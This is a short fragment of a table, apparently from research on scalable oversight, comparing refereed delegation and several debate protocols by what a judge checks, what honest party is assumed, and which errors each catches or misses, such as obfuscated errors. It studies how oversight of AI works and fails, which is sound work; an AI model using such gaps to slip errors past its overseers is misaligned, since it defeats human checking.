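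| Refereed delegation | About 21 pairs of codes and one machine step | At least one honest server | Departures from the program | Faults in the program, and faults that all servers share | No |
| Debate | 20 choices of branch and one step | An honest debater who can locate the error | Errors that the debater can locate | Obfuscated errors | Only in a separate debate, if a debater has evidence |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One step, perhaps judged many times | An honest debater who can check the full reasoning | Any written step that people would judge wrong | Errors that people would not recognise | As for debate |
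| Prover–estimator debate | One claim at the bottom | An honest estimator with about as much computing power as the prover | Wrong answers on average, even if obfuscated | Some wrong answers to individual questions | As for debate |
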